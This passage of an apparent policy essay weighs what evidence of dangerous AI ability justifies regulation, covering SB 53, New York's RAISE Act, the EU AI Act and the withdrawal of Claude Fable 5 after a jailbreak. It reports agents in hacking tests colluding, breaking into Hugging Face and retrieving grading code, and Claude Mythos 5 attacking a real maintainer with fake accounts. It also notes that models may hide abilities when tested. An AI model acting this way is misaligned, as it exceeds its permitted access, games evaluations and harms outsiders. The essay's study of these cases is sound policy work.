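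That allows an estimate, but not a precise one. If each of three parts could lie anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the product could be anything from 0.1 to 73 percent. Maximin doesn't require a precise figure, but it offers little help in deciding how much a precaution should cost.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating can keep the evidence from being gathered. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Industry also funds much of the research on AI. Five of the seventeen researchers who called for evidence-based policy had company ties that their article did not list.

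Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as documentation and reporting requirements. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing the first kind, but consider it a reason to adopt the second. Their fifteen proposals include model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

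The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Bommasani and his colleagues also wanted incident reporting and more testing. They still disagree about what a government should do if the results are alarming but inconclusive. Reporting rules also impose a burden, though Casper and colleagues think it is small. A developer that writes its own reports can still choose what to emphasise.

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio with the backing of some 30 countries, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Its 2026 edition explains that AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A duty to report partly avoids this dilemma, since it is less burdensome than a ban and gives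 governments better information for their next decision.

### Laws that oblige developers to produce evidence

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). The law, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's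 control.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must set thresholds for dangerous abilities and explain how the developer will reduce the risk, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. Developers also publish a report with each new model. Large ones send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). These summaries matter because a model can cause damage before anyone sells it.

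SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. If a test shows that a model can help make a biological weapon, the state cannot block its release on those grounds. The state can seek a fine if the developer breaks a promise in its own framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes its reasons. The maximum fine is only 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue at which a developer counts as large.

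New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it to be closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The version the legislature originally passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amendments removed this prohibition, which might have allowed the state to act on a test result.

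The EU went further with its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Those who sign commit to defining levels of risk in advance and not proceeding if the risk is unacceptable.

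Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself since 2 August 2026. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects, so the Commission can act before anyone is harmed.

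| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable since | January 2026 | From January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
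| Can the authority restrict a model because of a capability demonstration alone? | No | No | Yes, if the demonstration supports a serious concern |

A threshold based on computing power is sometimes a poor proxy for danger, because a smaller model may have a dangerous ability that a larger one lacks. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for reporting rules, where including a harmless model leads only to unnecessary paperwork. Using the same threshold to ban models would be harder to defend. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to a California Legislature analysis.

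### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

No US federal law lets the government block a dangerous AI model, but in June 2026 it found another way to block one. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to selected partners. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

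The next evening, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

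The evidence was a proof-of-concept jailbreak in which Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The jailbreak therefore showed almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

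Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers could repeat the comparison on models already available. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked ordinary questions that defenders need AI to answer, and that the government's response seemed disproportionate.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. An official said instead that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). Delaying a model so that defenders can prepare is reasonable, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for the same reason. But that argument would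 have applied equally before Fable 5's release, and a source close to Anthropic says the government knew about the launch in advance and did not object.

On the published evidence, the withdrawal was a false alarm. It left users without access to the models for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Fortune, 2026), and users regained access the next day.

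Afterward, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair process based on technical facts.

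### Review of unreleased models

Since 2024, American officials had been testing some models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which asks developers to cooperate more closely and calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

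The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. Just Security argues that the order could not have done so without a supporting law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow and that the review may be too short to identify every risk.

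In practice, developers may find it difficult to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had requested this. The administration approved a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic served as a threat to other developers. The progressive think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and a right to challenge them in court. The free-market James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing and warns that any administration could use a licensing system as a political weapon.

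Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

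*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". The claim is unconfirmed, and the article does not name the models or its sources, or explain what evidence led to the decisions. The models may include some whose restrictions were already public, such as Fable 5, Mythos 5 and perhaps GPT-5.6, and may also include some that the public has never heard of.

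VandeHei thought the secret reviews looked like smart, proactive governance. They may be, since publishing a benchmark for hacking could help attackers, and the NSA has expertise that few other agencies have. But outsiders can't tell whether the government acts on strong evidence or repeats the mistake it appears to have made with Fable 5 unless they know which models it restricted and why. Publishing the number of models reviewed, cleared and delayed would reveal much less than publishing the tests.

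### The incidents of July 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks without supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

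According to OpenAI, on 19 July five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed settings in the test and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot".

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its hacking safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October that the attack had done no harm. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful.

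Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere. Anthropic described Mythos 5's conduct as a severe form of dishonesty.

The Hugging Face break-in was an incident because agents entered another company's systems without permission. The British case was closer to a near miss. Since July, there has been direct evidence that some models that can hack will do so outside their tests, under conditions their testers had believed were safe enough. Before then, a sceptic could reasonably have said that nobody knew whether they would.

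The incidents also exposed a gap in rules that focus on a model's release, because both occurred during testing. The American framework gives officials access to a model shortly before its developer shares it with others, which may be long after the first dangerous test. SB 53 covers internal use, but mainly by requiring developers to assess and report its risks.

### Lawsuits and investigations

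Part of the official response was already under way when the incidents became known. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that the White House completed its framework weeks after agents breached companies. But the June executive order had already set a 1 August deadline, so the timing alone doesn't show that the incidents prompted the framework. The government had also planned the classified benchmark and the voluntary reviews before anyone knew about the break-in.

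On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Until then, the state had relied on developers to describe possible harms under SB 53, but in this case it asked a court to decide whether OpenAI should have prevented a particular harm.

A developer's own test results could become important in such a case because they may show what it knew before the harm occurred. This gives a company a reason to fix a danger it has documented, but also a reason not to document it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer could use engineers' emails about possible defects in court. They argue that the law should therefore require companies to keep such records. The lawsuit strengthens their argument by giving developers a concrete example of the legal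 risk.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they tested and contained their models, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The plan was known only from press reporting, and opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

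The Commission may have difficulty acting on the July incidents because they happened during tests. The AI Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, the EU could restrict a model because of a dangerous test result but might be unable to punish a developer for letting the test itself get out of control. The incidents also occurred shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, although the duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

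None of these incidents is known to have come close to the 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that California uses to define a catastrophe. They are good evidence that developers can lose control of agents during hacking tests, and they justify stricter isolation and faster reporting. The 700 agents that joined the attack do not count as 700 separate failures, because they shared information and worked on the same test. The break-in provides almost no evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so regulators still have only the kind of evidence about that danger that they had before July.

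## What carries over to demonstrations of dangerous AI ability

Institutions in the nine cases accepted very different evidence, depending mostly on what they wanted to do with it.

| Case | Evidence that sufficed | Action it allowed | Who had to prove what | Reversible? | Can anyone count the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court rulings on lead, benzene and virginiamycin | A reasoned case for a real or significant risk | Limits and bans | The regulator, that the risk was real | In law, but the measures tended to last | Rarely |
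| Drug side effects | A few striking reports, then an excess over the expected number | Monitoring, warnings, pauses | Mostly the regulator, that a link was plausible | Mostly | Partly, from later label changes |
| Heart-rhythm tests | A small change in the QT interval | More ECGs, warnings, refusal | The company, that the effect was small | Yes, but companies rarely revive dropped drugs | Misses yes, false alarms no |
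| Software repair orders | Attempted attacks, or a flaw that is exposed and easy to exploit | Repair within days or weeks | CISA, that attacks were real or likely | Usually | Yes, from later attacks |
| Zero-day disclosure | A proof of concept | A report to the maker, later publication | The agency that wants secrecy | No | Partly, from rediscoveries |
| Exclusion of suppliers | Access, plus a hostile state's power over the supplier | Removal or a national ban | The government, but judges defer to it | In law, but lost customers may not return | Not by outsiders |
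| Replacement of encryption | A theoretical attack and a long migration | New standards over many years | Nobody formally | Only slowly | Sometimes, decades later |
| AI developers | A test that could not exclude danger, or working exploits | Stronger safeguards, limited release | The developer, under its own policy | Yes, while it controls the model | Rarely |
| Governments and frontier AI | One jailbreak (US); a serious concern (EU) | Suspension or restriction | Unclear in the US; the Commission in the EU | Yes | Sometimes, by testing other models |

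In most of these cases, an institution with weak evidence took a small step that it could reverse, and waited for better evidence before taking a more disruptive one. A few striking reports are enough for the European Medicines Agency to investigate a drug, but not to withdraw it. CISA can order a repair after failed attacks on a decoy because most repairs do little damage.

Replacing encryption is an exception. Governments began this work based on a theory, even though it costs billions of dollars, because the possible loss is huge and migration takes years. The TikTok law and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 are harder to defend in this way. In both cases, the government imposed a heavy cost on one company without public proof that anyone had used its product to cause the feared harm. Judges deferred to the government over TikTok, and no procedure required it to publish its reasons over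 Fable 5. Other exceptions run in the opposite direction, as many organisations leave software flaws unrepaired even when attackers are known to use them. The evidence an institution needs therefore depends partly on who pays for the action and who can demand an explanation.

### Thresholds, controls and scores

Drug regulators and AI developers both respond to possible dangers in stages. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic drafted a scale for jailbreaks that would add finer stages, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0, however easily it works.

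A full AI version of the drug regulators' procedure would need a published response for each level and a way for a model to move down as well as up. The main obstacle is that there is no agreement on how much danger is acceptable. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that the first version of Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe by numbers of deaths and dollars without rigorous justification. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI, argues that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk systems, and that some uses have no accident record to derive them from.

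The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained after the Fable 5 episode that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but considers the FDA more predictable than the White House because the FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks.

A test that finds no danger would be easier to trust if it included a positive control, like the reference drug in a heart-rhythm study. In an uplift trial, one group could get help known to work, such as coaching from an expert. If that group did no better than people with only the internet, the trial could not have detected a helpful model either. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 did not include such a group.

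To check tests that a model takes alone, a developer could train a copy of the model to do a difficult but harmless task, and then to fail at it unless the prompt contains a password. Good testers should be able to bring out the ability without the password. Such a check might have exposed the gaps in elicitation that Anthropic admitted to in October 2024. Trials with volunteers face more obstacles. An extra group makes a trial more expensive, and coaching volunteers to plan a biological attack would be dangerous. Researchers would have to substitute a harmless laboratory task, and the result would be less informative about weapons.

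Scoring alarms is harder, because it requires knowing which ones were right. European drug regulators could check their statistical alerts against the side effects listed on labels. There is no comparable list of AI catastrophes, and nobody should want to wait for catastrophes to happen in order to compile one. Carpenter and Ezell (2024, *An FDA for AI?*) point out that drug regulators have known for decades which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. Regulators can also pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, whereas developers and users keep modifying AI models.

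Even if it eventually became clear which decisions were right, there would be too few decisions to learn much from. If a developer restricted ten models and correctly estimated that each had an independent 10 percent chance of being dangerous, there would still be a 35 percent chance that none was. Finding that all ten were safe would therefore be weak evidence that the developer had been too cautious.

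Developers could still score narrower predictions. When they restrict a model, they could state how likely it is that outsiders will confirm its exploits, that weaker models can't produce them, and that a rival will catch up within six months. They would learn the answers soon enough to use them. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to find that weaker models could match what the Fable 5 jailbreak had produced. Outsiders can also test some estimates without waiting for a disaster, as METR did when it checked Anthropic's research speed.

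### Deadlines, outsiders and lead time

Fixed deadlines like Project Zero's could give an AI developer a set number of days to respond to a serious jailbreak. They could also make a government's restriction expire unless the government produced new evidence. The American framework for reviewing unreleased models limits early access to 30 days. But the order against Fable 5, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the government's concern, which made it hard to know what would end the restriction.

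A disclosure deadline works best when the problem can be fixed. Anthropic could train a classifier against one known jailbreak, but it thinks making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If a finder published every jailbreak after 90 days, some would reach attackers with no fix expected. A deadline for a first response and a public explanation would avoid this problem.

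Outside confirmation is further along. The UK AI Security Institute tests models itself, and METR has access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. Anthropic also reports that government researchers found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, though a company's summary of an outside test is weaker evidence than a report from the testers. For outside confirmation to be complete, outsiders would need access that the developer could not withdraw and the right to publish their conclusions.

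Drug makers accept such scrutiny because they can't sell a drug without approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies lack this motive, since large ones can treat fines as an ordinary expense. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a warning by the researcher Schuett that the high cost of pausing development encourages superficial compliance. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of an approval system for frontier AI, but only after other measures have prepared for it.

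Approval would not solve everything. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research. They also note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while METR has a handful of people at Anthropic.

*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends keeping incident reports separate from liability and having independent authorities investigate, as aviation does. Separating reports from liability could lead developers who fear lawsuits to report more frankly, but a law would have to define the protection narrowly, so that a developer could not escape responsibility for harm by reporting it.

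Lead-time reasoning, as in Mosca's inequality for encryption, carries over well. If defenders need nine months to prepare and a model without safeguards will have the dangerous ability in three months, they should have started six months ago. Anthropic used similar reasoning in Project Glasswing and in the safety margin of its first policy.

It is hard to estimate how long a lead over rivals will last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Toby Ord's study of the American atomic bomb project, whose secrets Soviet spies stole despite tight security. Ord concluded that an AI project with equally good security would still leak its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. Developers therefore can't count on having time for safety research once they have a dangerous model. This favours preparing before a demonstration. Because the evidence is weakest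 then, it also favours preparations that waste little money or effort if the danger never appears.

### Where the comparisons fail

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is digital, difficult to detect and useful throughout the economy. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show why a policy would not work for AI. Several practices from the other cases fail when applied to AI, in ways that affect the choice of threshold.

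Regulators can take a drug off the market, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can modify it or run it without the safeguards. Publishing weights is like publishing a zero-day in this respect, so the developer should have stronger evidence of safety before publishing them than before offering the same model through its own servers. Theft creates a similar problem before release. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug its maker has abandoned is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a thief could use an unreleased model.

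Unlike a volunteer's heart, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers can add a positive control by deliberately hiding an ability in a copy of the model and checking whether testers find it. This only partly solves the problem, because testers who find that ability may still miss one that the original model hides in another way.

AI test results also go out of date. A molecule's effect on the heart doesn't change after the study, but users can make an AI model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing time. The abilities of rival models change too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls testing before release a "moving target" for this reason, and adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than in medicine or aviation.

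Anthropic illustrates the problem with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A restriction could therefore stop being useful within months without any change in the model. Regulators need a current baseline to notice this, and a fixed one like OpenAI's to see how far the danger has grown.

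Kasirzadeh adds that attackers could combine several models that are each below the threshold. Drug regulators face a similar problem with interactions, as when a second medicine made terfenadine dangerous, but they can at least list the common combinations.

The same ability can help defenders. Suppose a model would help attackers do $50 million of extra damage in a year and help defenders prevent $80 million. Withholding it from everyone would increase the expected damage by $30 million. This is why Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from writing exploits, but allows it to find many flaws that other models can find. Giving defenders early access helps them more, since they get the benefit before attackers do. Early access is less useful against biological weapons if developing and distributing a treatment takes much longer than installing a software update.

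### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's study for the US health secretary, reconstructs how officials made the decision.

The alarm began at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that 13 soldiers fell ill with a swine flu virus and one of them died. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected up to about 230 recruits, though officials at the time thought the number might be as high as 500. Three laboratories identified the virus independently, and it had spread from person to person. But investigators never found it outside the camp, and by the end of February it had disappeared from the camp.

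Officials feared a repeat of 1918, when a related virus killed about 500,000 Americans. Few people under 50 were likely to have immunity, and leading experts assumed that such a large change in the virus would lead to a pandemic. When the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not discuss these figures. David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control, wrote to his superiors of a "strong possibility". Later that month, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

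Most of the advisers' range of probabilities was high enough to justify the expense. Sencer and Millar (2006) give the programme's budget as $137 million in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion. Vaccination was worth the money at any probability above 2.3 percent if it prevented all of a $6 billion loss, or above 4.6 percent if it prevented half. Assuming a probability of 10 percent, Schoenbaum and colleagues found a programme for adults aged 25 and over worthwhile if more than 59 percent accepted the vaccine. Their study appeared on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began.

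In November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) identified 532 patients who had recently received the vaccine. Some would have fallen ill anyway, and the study attributed just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations to the vaccine. With 40 million people vaccinated, that is nearly 400 extra cases. An early estimate of one death per 2 million vaccinations implies about 20 deaths.

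Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticised the officials for deciding too much at once. The order for vaccine was urgent because manufacturers needed fertilised eggs, and farmers were about to slaughter the roosters. The decision to vaccinate people could have waited for months. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but those at the meeting never settled the question. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have prepared for mass vaccination but set a trigger for starting it, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

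Sencer's staff had rejected a stockpile because the vaccine took two weeks to work, and air travellers could spread flu across the country in days. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had predicted a pandemic, later defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar also argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, though they accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. But leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. Waiting still carried a risk, because two months might have been too slow for a fast pandemic.

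However, that risk was shrinking. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent in March, and that if one was coming, there was an 80 percent chance it would cause another visible outbreak by October. When no outbreak appeared, the chance of a pandemic would have fallen to about 2 percent. But the officials had no estimate to revise. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that Ford had no grounds for changing course while his advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

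AI developers use similar language when they say they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare safeguards and warn defenders, but it isn't enough to decide when to withhold a model or lift a restriction. Anthropic and OpenAI handled preparation better than the officials of 1976 handled waiting, since both companies had safeguards ready when their tests became inconclusive. The companies could also state in advance which results would make them change their plans, as Neustadt and Fineberg recommended for vaccination.

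### A release decision with numbers

Suppose a developer has trained a model that might help a novice carry out a biological attack, and that such an attack would cause $10 billion in losses. The developer must choose among three options for the next year. Releasing the model with ordinary safeguards would cost nothing extra. Strong safeguards would cost $10 million, mostly because they block legitimate requests, and would remove 80 percent of the added risk. Withholding the model would cost $60 million in lost sales and benefits to users, and would remove all of the added risk.

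Let p be the probability that an ordinary release leads to an attack that would not otherwise happen. The table shows each option's cost plus the remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars.

| p | Ordinary safeguards | Strong safeguards | Withhold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 1 | 10.2 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 12 | 60 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| 5% | 500 | 110 | 60 |

Ordinary safeguards are the cheapest option if p is below 0.125 percent, releasing the model with strong safeguards is cheapest if p is between 0.125 and 2.5 percent, and withholding the model is cheapest if p is higher. These thresholds depend on the size of the loss. If an attack would cost $100 billion, withholding would be cheapest at any p above 0.25 percent.

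Suppose the loss is $10 billion, and the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model gives novices real help and a 5 percent chance of an attack if it does. Then p is 1 percent, so strong safeguards are best. The developer then runs an uplift trial that has a 10 percent chance of finding help when there is none. The value of the result also depends on how often the trial would detect real help, which a positive control can help establish.

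| Trial result | Chance that the model gives real help | p | Best choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No trial | 20% | 1% | Strong safeguards |
| No help found; trial detects 50% of real help | 12% | 0.61% | Strong safeguards |
| No help found; trial detects 95% | 1.4% | 0.07% | Ordinary safeguards |
| Help found; trial detects 95% | 70% | 3.5% | Withhold |

A reassuring result should change the decision if it comes from a good trial, but not if it comes from a poor one. If the model may have recognised that it was being tested and hidden its ability, the developer should treat an otherwise good trial as a poor one.

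A test of the safeguards could also change the decision. With p at 1 percent, strong safeguards are better than withholding only if they prevent more than half of the added risk. If outside testers found that they prevented 30 percent, the total cost of that option would rise from $30 million to $80 million. The developer should then withhold the model, even though it had learned nothing new about the model's abilities.

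If the developer wanted to publish the weights, strong safeguards would no longer be an option, because anyone could run the model without them. Withholding would then be better at any p above 0.6 percent, so even a reassuring result from the poor trial would not quite justify publication. This threshold counts only the first year's risk. The developer could not recall the weights, so the risk in later years would strengthen the case for withholding them.
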